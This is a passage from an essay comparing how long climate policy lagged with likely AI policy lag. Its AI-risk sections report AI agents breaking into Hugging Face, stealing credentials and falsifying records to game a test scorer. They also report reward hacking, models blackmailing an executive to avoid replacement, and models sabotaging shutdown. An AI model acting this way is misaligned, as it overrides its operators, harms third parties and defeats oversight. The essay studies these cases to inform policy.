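# Differences between climate change and AI risk that bear on how long policy lags

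## How long climate policy lagged, and how to count a lag

Climate change is the warming of the Earth, caused mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. AI risk is a looser term for the harm that artificial intelligence systems might do, from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. People who write about AI policy often compare the two because governments might be as slow to act on AI as they were on climate change. Scientists described the danger of climate change decades before governments accepted any legal duty to cut emissions.

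How good the forecast is depends on how the two dangers differ. It also depends on how the lag is calculated, which people tend to overlook. A policy lag is the time from a starting date, usually a warning, to a response date, usually a law or a treaty. For climate change, the lag can be anywhere from four years to well over a century, depending on which dates one chooses.

### From Arrhenius to Paris

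In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*, calculated how ground temperature would change with the amount of carbon dioxide (which he called "carbonic acid") in the air. He found that doubling the gas would add about 5°C near the equator and about 6°C at high latitudes. Histories of climate science often start with this paper, which Arrhenius wrote to explain the ice ages and not as a warning. It includes a passage on coal that he translated from his colleague Arvid Högbom. Högbom estimated that a year's coal burning added carbon dioxide equal to about a thousandth of what was already in the air, but he thought the weathering of rocks removed about as much, and he regarded the industrial contribution as temporary.

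For decades nobody could measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere well enough to see whether it was building up. Then, in March 1958, Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began a series of readings on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, describes the series as the longest direct record of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

Keeling's measurements reached the White House seven years later. In 1965, the President's Science Advisory Committee gave Lyndon Johnson *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report on nearly every kind of pollution. Five scientists, including Keeling, wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide. They expected the amount of the gas in the air to rise about 25 percent by 2000, and wrote that this might be enough to cause "measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate", which could be bad for people. But they said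 they could not usefully predict the size or kind of effects. According to Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later*, this was the first official warning on the subject from scientists to policy-makers.

President Carter's executive office then asked the National Academy of Sciences to look at the evidence, according to the document archive Climate Files, and in 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. International meetings of scientists followed in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985. In June 1988 James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate institute, told a US Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident the recent warming was not due to natural variation. Later that year, governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the science for them.

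Governments adopted the framework convention on 9 May 1992, and it took effect on 21 March 1994, according to UNFCCC's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. (UNFCCC stands for both the treaty and the UN office that administers it.) Under the convention, industrialized countries were to adopt climate policies and report on them, and were expected to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but none was bound to a cut. The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators agreed on 11 December 1997, did include binding cuts. It did not come into force until 16 February 2005, a delay that UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol* attributes to a complex ratification process. The Paris Agreement followed on 12 December 2015. UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* gives its goal as holding warming to "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels, with efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

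### Which warning, and which response

The table counts in calendar years from four possible warnings to three possible responses.

| Counting from | To the convention (adopted 1992) | To Kyoto (in force 2005) | To Paris (adopted 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 96 | 109 | 119 |
| Report to Johnson, 1965 | 27 | 40 | 50 |
| Charney report, 1979 | 13 | 26 | 36 |
| Hansen's testimony, 1988 | 4 | 17 | 27 |

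Every number in the table is correct, but a writer can choose one to make governments look slow or quick. The top row is the easiest to reject, because a scientist trying to explain glaciers was not warning anyone. The 1965 row is a better candidate, though weaker than it looks. The President's Science Advisory Committee, in its carbon dioxide appendix, proposed more measurement and research into offsetting the warming by other means, such as scattering reflective particles on the sea. The scientists estimated that making the Earth 1 percent more reflective would cost about $500 million a year. They did not suggest burning less fuel. Since nobody had given governments that advice in 1965, they could hardly be fifty years late in taking it.

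The columns need the same care, because "response" can mean at least three things.

One way to count the lag is to stop at the first official response of any kind. Johnson's letter at the front of the 1965 report asked government departments to consider its recommendations and report back to him, so on this measure the lag was zero. But the letter is about pollution in general and never mentions carbon dioxide. A stricter count might stop at Carter's request, 14 years later, or at the founding of the IPCC, 23 years later. Official responses take little effort, so a short lag to the first one is little evidence of how quickly substantial policy followed.

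A lag can also be counted to the first binding rule, meaning a law, treaty or regulation with legal consequences for those who break it. For emission cuts, that rule is the Kyoto Protocol, whose duties took effect in 2005. Using that date makes the policy look stronger than it was. Kyoto set targets for 37 countries and the European Union, which added up to an average cut of 5 percent below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified it, and China, as a developing country, had no target. Governments agreed in 2012 on a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020, but according to the UNFCCC, that amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

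The Paris Agreement complicates the column further because it is binding only in part. The UNFCCC describes it as a legally binding treaty, while *After Paris* (Perlo 2025) calls its core provisions on emissions non-binding. Countries must submit and update plans, but each country picks its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

The most demanding measure counts the lag until policy is adequate to its own stated goal. The aim of the 1992 convention, as the UNFCCC quotes it, is to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Carbon dioxide has not stabilized. NOAA measured 420.99 parts per million at Mauna Loa in March 2023 and 425.38 a year later. Perlo, a policy analyst at the French Center for AI Security, judges the Paris commitments a failure and points to a twelve-month stretch above 1.5°C. One year above the limit doesn't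 establish that, since scientists usually judge the limit against averages over about two decades. Nor does a rising concentration prove that today's policies will fail, because gases keep accumulating until emissions fall a long way. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, is much more optimistic and says that solar power is now cheaper than coal and the tide is "finally turning". Still, it would be hard to name a year in which policy caught up with the goal, so on this measure the lag from 1979 is 47 years and still growing.

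The fairest single figure for the lag is probably 26 years, from the first government-requested assessment devoted solely to climate change to the first legally required emissions cuts. Those requirements didn't cover most of the world's emissions, and the figure doesn't measure whether the cuts were large enough.

### When did the AI warnings start?

The same trouble comes up with AI, and it's worse, because the candidates are further apart in kind.

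Writing in *Science* in 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried that a machine that learns might act so fast that its operators would understand what it was doing too late to step in. They therefore needed to be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. Five years later, the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He was in favor of it, and thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he warned that all this held only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

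In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, expanded the proviso into a book, *Superintelligence*. He argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The first system to get far enough ahead might then take control permanently. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement included no mechanism, date or policy. It made news because of its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

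Those three companies are frontier developers, meaning they build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The danger that Wiener, Good and Bostrom had in mind is now called loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and cannot readily be stopped. AI policy also deals with other dangers, such as people using AI systems to make weapons, and a lag counted for one danger may not hold for another.

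None of these is clearly AI's equivalent of the 1979 Charney report. Wiener and Good wrote when no machine came close to what they described and there was no industry to regulate, so they are closer to Arrhenius than to Charney. Bostrom set out a mechanism, but no government had asked him for it. The 2023 statement carried public weight but had almost no content. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article published by the OECD in late 2024, lists other candidates for AI's "Villach" moment without settling on one: the release of ChatGPT, the open letters about existential risk, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in England, and the time a chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife.

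The length of a lag depends on which starting event is chosen. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, came 64 years after Wiener's article, ten years after Bostrom's book and 14 months after the extinction statement. The 14 months can't measure how quickly the EU responded to the statement, because the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021. Treating any lag as a response time requires evidence that the earlier event influenced the later one.

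### The margin

A policy lag does harm only if it is longer than the time from the warning to serious harm. Safety therefore depends on the margin, which is that time minus the lag, rather than on the lag alone.

Write W for the year of the warning, R for the year of the response and H for the year of serious harm. The lag is R − W, and so

margin = (H − W) − (R − W) = H − R.

Where we start counting the lag doesn't affect whether policy arrives in time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI does serious harm in 2040 and an adequate rule takes effect in 2035. The rule comes five years before the harm whether we count from Wiener's warning or from the 2023 statement.

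Nobody knows R, the response date, for AI, and the usual way to guess it is to add a past lag to a recent warning. Kyoto entered into force 26 years after the Charney report, and the same lag after the 2023 statement on AI risk would put binding limits on AI in 2049. The Paris Agreement came 50 years after the 1965 report to President Johnson, but the same lag after Good's 1965 paper would put an AI treaty in 2015, a date that has already passed. The method gives sensible answers only if the two warnings were at a similar stage, which is a matter of judgment.

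### The argument from precedent

The argument from precedent is that the climate record is the best available guide to how long AI policy will take. The strongest form of this argument doesn't depend on the two problems being alike in every way.

Climate change was in some ways well suited to quick action. Scientists were measuring carbon dioxide in the atmosphere from 1958, and by 2001, as Perlo notes, they agreed very strongly on the human cause. Governments had a standing scientific panel, and from 1995 they met every year to negotiate. They still acted slowly, and much of the delay had little to do with the science. A country that cuts emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each country is tempted to let the others go first. Rich companies stood to lose money, and American politicians would not accept a cap on emissions that left China free to burn coal.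 AI policy faces a version of each obstacle. A country that holds its developers back bears the loss alone, the companies are among the richest in the world, and Perlo thinks the rivalry between the United States and China raises sharper security fears over AI than it did over emissions. The science of AI risk is also not settled. Anyone who expects governments to act faster on AI would need to explain what has changed.

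Writers who cite this record mostly use it to argue for acting quickly. Perlo wants governments to start drafting binding agreements now, so that a text is ready if severe risks become concrete. He notes that negotiators at the first UN climate conference, in 1995, pressed for binding commitments years before the science was settled. An energy-policy researcher writing in Resources in 2026 calls AI "climate change on steroids" and asks whether AI policy, like carbon pricing in Washington, will be well researched but never adopted. He cites the economist Martin Weitzman's point that a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong policy even when nobody knows how small it is. The OECD article instead compares the pace of scientific assessment with the predicted pace of AI. The IPCC took nearly a decade to set up and another two years to publish its first report, whereas some people in the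 AI industry were predicting human-level AI within three years. The article favors having the UN build agreement among governments at its own pace while a separate body reports quickly on extreme risks.

Second Thoughts uses the same history to argue for patience. It argues that the slow decades were partly useful because campaigners built the organizations that later shaped large climate laws, and engineers made alternatives to fossil fuels cheap. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now.

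That reading also reveals a weakness in the argument. If governments waited partly because clean energy was very expensive, then part of the climate lag was due to the price of technology such as solar panels, and there's no reason to carry that part over to AI. Second Thoughts expects AI safety measures to cost a trivial amount compared with rebuilding the world's energy system. That may be optimistic if the measure is slowing AI development, which would cost whatever the faster systems would have earned. Either way, the 26-year lag had several causes, and we can't tell from the number alone how much each contributed.

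The same complaint applies to any argument from a single analogy. An analogy supports a conclusion only if the features that produced the result in the old case are present in the new one, and one case isn't enough to identify those features. A forecaster with twenty past dangers could also estimate the usual range of lags, which is impossible with only one. The estimate then depends on which case the forecaster picks. Someone who starts from the 1987 treaty that protected the ozone layer will expect governments to move a good deal faster than someone who starts from Kyoto. Second Thoughts allows that limits on nuclear proliferation may be a better model than climate change in one respect, because clean energy can now often beat dirty energy on cost, while safe AI is unlikely to gain that kind of advantage over unsafe AI.

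The objection removes one estimate of the lag without supplying another, so it doesn't show that AI policy will be quick. Without better evidence, the slow, well-documented precedent of climate policy is still a reason to worry. The sensible next step is to look at the differences between climate change and AI risk one at a time.

### Five differences

Five of them could plausibly change the delay.

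- **How people know about the danger.** Instruments have recorded the main steps from burning fuel to a warmer planet, while the case for loss of control rests at one or more steps on reasoning.
- **How soon the harm would come.** The worst effects of climate change lie decades or more ahead, and some forecasters put the worst effects of AI within a few years.
- **How the harm grows.** Each extra ton of carbon dioxide does a little more damage, but an AI system that escapes control might do almost none until some level of capability and a great deal after it.
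- **How many sources there are.** Nearly everyone on Earth causes some emissions, whereas a handful of companies in a couple of countries hold most of the compute, the chips and processing needed to train and run frontier models.
- **Who gives the warning.** For much of the history of climate policy few people in the fossil fuel industry admitted the problem, and in AI some of the loudest alarms come from the people building the systems.

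For each difference, we can ask whether it is real and whether it would change the length of the delay. The second question is harder to answer, and the obvious way to try is to find a past danger with the same feature and see how governments or companies behaved.

Such cases can refute a general claim more easily than they can support one. One prompt global treaty refutes the idea that governments can never act promptly together, and one slow response to a danger shows that the features of that danger don't guarantee speed. But a single case can't isolate a cause, because the feature of interest always comes with others. When programmers repaired the world's computers before the year 2000, they had a deadline that nobody could dispute, but they also knew how to make the repair, and no industry stood to gain from leaving it undone. Their success fits the idea that a near deadline speeds things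 up, but it doesn't show how much the deadline contributed. The climate record counts against the hopeful idea that governments will act on AI once someone can measure the danger, because Keeling was measuring carbon dioxide in 1958 and the first binding cuts took effect 47 years later.

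## Known by measurement or by argument: the carbon dioxide record and the evidence on AI

The case that burning fuel warms the planet has four steps. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat, its concentration in the air is rising, the added gas keeps a certain amount of energy from escaping to space, and that energy raises the temperature. By 1979 scientists had evidence for all four, but some of it was measured and some calculated, and the last step took a fair amount of judgment. The climate threat is not fully measured and the AI threat is not purely speculative, although people who compare the two often describe them that way.

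### From fuel to warming

In 1859 the Irish physicist John Tyndall measured how much heat different gases absorb. He sent heat through a tube filled with one gas at a time and measured the loss with a device that turns heat into electric current. Oxygen and nitrogen, which make up nearly all of dry air, let the heat through, but carbon dioxide and water vapor absorbed part of it.

It took another century to establish that the concentration was rising. Keeling's first reading on Mauna Loa, on 29 March 1958, was 313 parts per million (ppm), according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). The average for May 2026, when the yearly cycle peaks, was 432.0 ppm. NOAA has taken its own measurements alongside the Scripps series since 1974, and its average for the same month was 432.3 ppm, within a tenth of a percent of the Scripps figure. The June figure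 in NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026) is slightly lower, at 431.44 ppm, as expected once northern plants start their summer growth.

Charney's panel connected the rise in carbon dioxide with fuel use in the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979). Between 1958 and 1979 the air had gained about 42 billion tons of carbon, while people had burned fuel containing about 78 billion, more than enough to explain the increase. The rest of the carbon from fuel had gone into the sea and perhaps the forests, though the panel couldn't say in what proportions.

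Climate scientists call the energy that the added gas holds back the radiative forcing, and they express it in watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published the usual formula in 1998:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the new one and ln is the natural logarithm. For a doubling, C / C₀ is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.693, so the forcing is 5.35 × 0.693, or 3.7 watts per square meter. The relationship is logarithmic because carbon dioxide already blocks nearly all the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so adding more increases absorption mainly at the edges of that band. Going from 280 to 560 ppm therefore has the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120. The rise from Keeling's first reading to the latest May average produces a forcing of 5.35 × ln(432 / 313), or about 1.7 watts per square meter.

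The Charney panel didn't have this formula, but several groups had calculated the forcing for a doubling, and the panel settled on about 4 watts per square meter, give or take 25 percent. It trusted the figure because physicists had checked the methods against laboratory measurements and, less directly, against satellite readings. It also used the figure to judge that another group's estimate from that year, 6 to 8 watts, was 1.5 to 2 times too large. Direct measurement of the effect at ground level came much later. In 2015 Daniel Feldman and colleagues reported that in Oklahoma and Alaska, the heat radiation reaching the ground from carbon dioxide had grown by about 0.2 watts per square meter over a decade.

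Calculating the warming from the forcing is harder. The panel wrote the relationship as ΔT = ΔQ / λ, where ΔQ is the forcing, ΔT is the eventual warming and λ is the number of extra watts the Earth sheds for each degree it warms. Anything that reduces the planet's ability to shed heat lowers λ and raises the warming. The panel started with the simplest case and added the complications one at a time.

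| What the calculation includes | λ (watts per square meter per degree) | Warming for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide alone | 4 | 1°C |
| Plus water vapor, since warmer air holds more of it and it also absorbs heat | 2 | 2°C |
| Plus melting snow and ice, which leaves a darker surface | 1.7 | 2.4°C |

Given the uncertainty in λ, this method gave a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C. The panel relied more on computer models of the whole atmosphere. It had five sets of results, three from Syukuro Manabe's group at NOAA and two from James Hansen's at NASA, and only one was in print. Manabe's results were between about 2 and 3°C, and Hansen's were 3.5 and 3.9°C. The panel thought that Manabe's models probably understated some of the feedbacks and that Hansen's overstated them. It took 2°C as a lower bound and 3.5°C, from the more realistic of Hansen's models, as an upper one, and described these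 bounds as "at best informed guesses." To allow for error, it lowered the bottom by half a degree and raised the top by a whole degree, because high clouds made the upper bound less certain. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C.

We can still call this a measured mechanism, a causal chain whose main steps scientists have observed with instruments. But the number that mattered most to governments came from models and judgment, and nobody had yet detected the warming. The panel thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay it by several decades. In the foreword, Verner Suomi, chair of the board that oversaw the study, warned that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late."

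The timing also depended on how much fuel people would burn, which no instrument could measure. The panel expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2030 if fuel use kept growing at 4 percent a year, but not until well into the twenty-second century if fuel use stayed flat.

### The argument for loss of control

The case for loss of control, roughly as Bostrom and later writers made it, can also be put in four steps. Each is a general claim about how AI systems behave or how well people can supervise them.

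1. Capable AI systems pursue goals, in the sense that they keep working toward a result over many steps and find ways around obstacles.
2. Their goals can differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. Resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so these systems will tend to acquire resources and avoid being shut down.
4. The systems' capabilities can outrun people's ability to supervise them.

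If all four are true, an AI system could end up working against its operators using means they can't take away. We can call this an argument-based mechanism because the chain rests partly on reasoning. When Bostrom published his book in 2014, no AI system could act on a goal for long enough to test it. Researchers can now test parts of it with AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one. Most of these tests are artificial, but in July 2026 an unplanned event occurred outside the laboratory.

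### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was a technical report by OpenAI. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside researchers who worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

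The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into software through one specified weakness and bring back some data as proof. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to see the most the models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Many of the exercises seem to be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 exercises, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed among themselves.

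Agents stuck on such exercises started looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code inside its dataset service, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

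The agents did all this to get a passing score. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for information about the automatic scorer. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required data, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject an answer they had reached the wrong way. OpenAI had never set up that check.

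Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." That fits what the outside researchers found, but it is only partly reassuring, because the agents' reasoning also shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 that had already been on the message board for some hours, more than 90 percent joined in anyway. At least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

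OpenAI was slow to recognize what was happening. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the breach a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

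The incident showed that AI agents can organize an attack on a real company without being told to. It's less clear how often this would happen. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that required impossible exercises, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In a test OpenAI devised afterward, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The figure is OpenAI's own and applies to one setup.

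Wijk and colleagues can't settle the matter, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced it. Those questions matter most to anyone interested in loss of control. According to The Decoder, METR had separately documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so misbehaving agents are at least not unique to OpenAI.

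### How well the evidence supports each premise

The premise that capable systems pursue goals is now the easiest to accept, but it was still doubtful in early 2025. In a simulation that the company Andon Labs published that February, models had to run a vending machine business, ordering stock and paying a daily fee, and every model had runs in which it lost track of what it was doing and never recovered. The ExploitGym agents kept going for days. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up, and that they were more likely to join the message board when it let them do more reasoning. One agent took on the job of coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others.

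The claim that such goals would last is still an inference. These agents were working toward a passing score on an exercise OpenAI had given them, and activity on the board dropped once a large batch of runs ended. They handed their work on to newcomers, so the project outlasted some of the agents that started it, but Bostrom was writing about a system that keeps one aim through everything it does.

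There is also good evidence that a model's goals can differ, at least in small ways, from the ones its developer intended. Training rewards models for passing tests, and models sometimes learn to pass them in ways the developer would never accept, which researchers call reward hacking. During training, OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the agent for doing so. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that this general kind of cheating had increased during the training before the incident.

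A 2025 experiment suggests that training a model in one bad habit can produce others, even ones as different as hostility to people. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code, and about 20 percent of its answers contained claims such as that humans should be enslaved by AI. The effect went away when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class, so it seems to have come from the apparent bad faith in the original examples. The experiment measured what the model wrote, which may not match what it would do as an agent.

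The evidence on whether AI systems seek resources and continued operation is more disputed. In June 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company, where the models came across messages showing that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and many of the others did so most of the time. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. In a variant where Claude had to consider whether the situation was a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

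Palisade Research, a US nonprofit, gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. The sabotage stopped when Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with a clearer instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. What had looked like self-preservation was apparently the model following one of two conflicting orders, the one about the math.

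The 2026 incident supports only half of this premise. The agents did acquire resources, including internet access, stolen credentials and administrator rights, because these helped with the task. OpenAI found the same tendency on a small scale in training, when it asked an agent to give a social media post a particular time. There was no button for that, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time there. But the agents at ExploitGym showed little attachment to their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own exercise or crash their own run, because the results would be useful to the others. Long-running agents even recruited volunteers and pressured those that had little left to lose.

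In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of whether AI capability can grow faster than oversight. They had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games. They estimated that a supervisor rated 400 points below the stronger model on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, would win about 52 percent of the time in a debate and less than 14 percent of the time in each of the other three games, one of which was to spot a back door hidden in code.

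The failure in July was more ordinary, in that people didn't act on the warning available to them. The models wrote out reasoning that people could follow, and OpenAI later found that its automatic review system, which wasn't running during the tests, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. With better habits, the company might have stopped the attack using tools it already owned.

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in which agents had falsified part of the record, though only in small trials. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The outside researchers had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They admit they can't rule out that it misled them.

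Still, by 25 July OpenAI had shut down the research model behind most of the hacking. Anyone who predicts loss of control from this incident has to assume that a more capable system would permanently escape supervision and do enormous damage. No experiment has come close to showing that, and it isn't obvious how one could do so safely.

### Two objections

Some critics think the step from these findings to human extinction is too large to base policy on. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base decisions on numerical estimates of extinction risk. A forecaster can calculate a probability from similar past events, as an insurer does for house fires, or from a well-tested theory. Extinction by AI has neither, so forecasters must rely on personal judgment, and they disagree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median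 estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among people with a record of accurate forecasts. Bhattacharya and Bera, who write a climate newsletter for the Indian newspaper Mint, consider the odds of 10 to 25 percent now in circulation "unscientific in their mathematical basis," but would still take them seriously.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the probabilities of extinction. But researchers can test whether models cheat and whether supervisors catch them without estimating that probability, and a government can respond directly to the results. The Charney panel likewise gave a range of temperatures and explained where the range came from, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

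The New York Times journalist Harlan reports that Leah Stokes, who teaches environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, complained in September 2026 that AI was taking up all the attention. She wrote that climate change, unlike AI, is not a hypothetical threat because it is already killing people, and she cited that summer's heat waves in Europe. Harlan adds that even the boldest predictions of extinction by AI are often vague about how it would happen.

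This argument has some force as a point about how to divide attention in 2026, but it is a weak reason to hold off on AI policy. The harm from climate change was also hypothetical in 1979, when the Charney panel warned that people might not notice the warming until much more of it was unavoidable. If governments should wait until a danger is killing people, they were right to do nothing about carbon dioxide in the 1980s, a conclusion Stokes would surely reject. Parts of the climate danger are still unmeasured. Katherine Richardson, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, told Harlan that nobody knows for certain whether people could thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer.

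### Acting before the evidence is in

AI systems change quickly, and good evidence about their risks takes time to collect. A government that makes rules early may burden developers with measures that turn out not to work, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may arrive first. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this problem the "evidence dilemma."

Researchers disagree about how much proof to ask for in the meantime. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and other computer scientists called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence and proposed ways to gather more of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 response by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argued that if governments set the standard of proof too high, they will neglect the risks that are hardest to study. It also pointed out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry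 in the 1980s had demanded more evidence as a way to put off regulation. It proposed that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, and listed 15 aims for such rules.

Bommasani and colleagues returned to the subject in *Science* later that year, and by then the two sides' positions were fairly close. Bommasani's group also wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure from companies, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. Casper and his co-authors still worry more about delay, while Bommasani's group worries more about rules based on speculation.

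The Hugging Face investigation is a good argument for the kind of rule both groups support. Wijk and colleagues could do their work because OpenAI let them in, whereas Keeling never needed an oil company's permission to measure the air on Mauna Loa. OpenAI agreed the list of questions with the researchers, chose the period they would cover, supplied the transcripts and had the right to remove confidential material. The researchers couldn't run the main model. They praise OpenAI for its openness and say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that, while drafting, they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. METR would like companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious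 ones.

### Would measurement shorten the lag?

A measured mechanism isn't enough to make governments act quickly. Binding cuts came 26 years after the Charney report and 17 years after Hansen testified that the warming itself had appeared. In the early 1980s Washington mostly responded by commissioning more science. The National Academies reexamined the Charney report's questions in 1982, and a second committee, which Congress had requested in 1980, produced a much longer study in 1983.

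None of this narrowed the range much. The IPCC still gave 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013, and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. Kyoto and Paris were both in force by then, so governments evidently didn't need a more precise figure to reach an agreement.

Measuring the harm was not enough to bring a quick response, and it wasn't always necessary either. The United States banned most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons in 1978, years before anyone had measured the ozone hole, and in 1976 it issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research without a known case of injury. The aerosol ban did rest partly on measurement, because chemists had already found the gases in the air and studied the reactions in the laboratory. The DNA guidelines are closer to AI in this respect, since the case for danger relied mostly on reasoning about experiments that nobody had tried.

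Measurement gave climate policy a set of agreed units. When one group of scientists put the forcing at 6 to 8 watts per square meter and others put it at 4, the Charney panel could determine which was wrong. Governments could write a 5 percent cut into the Kyoto Protocol because they agreed on what a ton of carbon dioxide was. AI risk has no such units. In the same report, OpenAI describes the Hugging Face incident both as an outlier and as evidence of a "critical shift in the security landscape." Both could be true, but there is no scale for showing how much the incident raised or lowered the danger. The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in for risk. That roughly indicates how capable the model is, but it indicates very little about whether the model would evade its operators.

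A danger with no unit of measurement is probably easier to dispute, though this effect is hard to separate from everything else that slows policy down. Having a measurement doesn't end the argument either. Many people who opposed emissions cuts accepted the carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa and argued instead about clouds, the cost of the cuts or China's emissions.

The lack of a unit for measuring AI risk should matter most for rules that set a limit. An AI counterpart to an emissions cap would have to set an acceptable level of risk, and without agreement on how to measure risk, such a rule could easily take as long as Kyoto did. Governments can require developers to test their models, report incidents and admit investigators without agreeing on any number. Legislators introduced bills after the Hugging Face incident, although it had killed no one and nobody could quantify how serious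 it was.

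## Harm within years or over decades: the Year 2000 computer repair and AI forecasts

Governments may find it easier to act on a danger five years away than on one fifty years away. Some forecasters expect serious harm from AI within a few years, which could make AI policy faster than climate policy. But a nearer danger also leaves less time to respond, so the urgency helps only if the policy lag shrinks by more than the time available does.

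### Why warming comes slowly

Most of the heat that greenhouse gases trap goes into the ocean, which warms slowly. In the foreword to the Charney report, the National Research Council called the ocean "the great and ponderous flywheel of the global climate system." A flywheel is a heavy wheel that takes a long time to speed up or stop.

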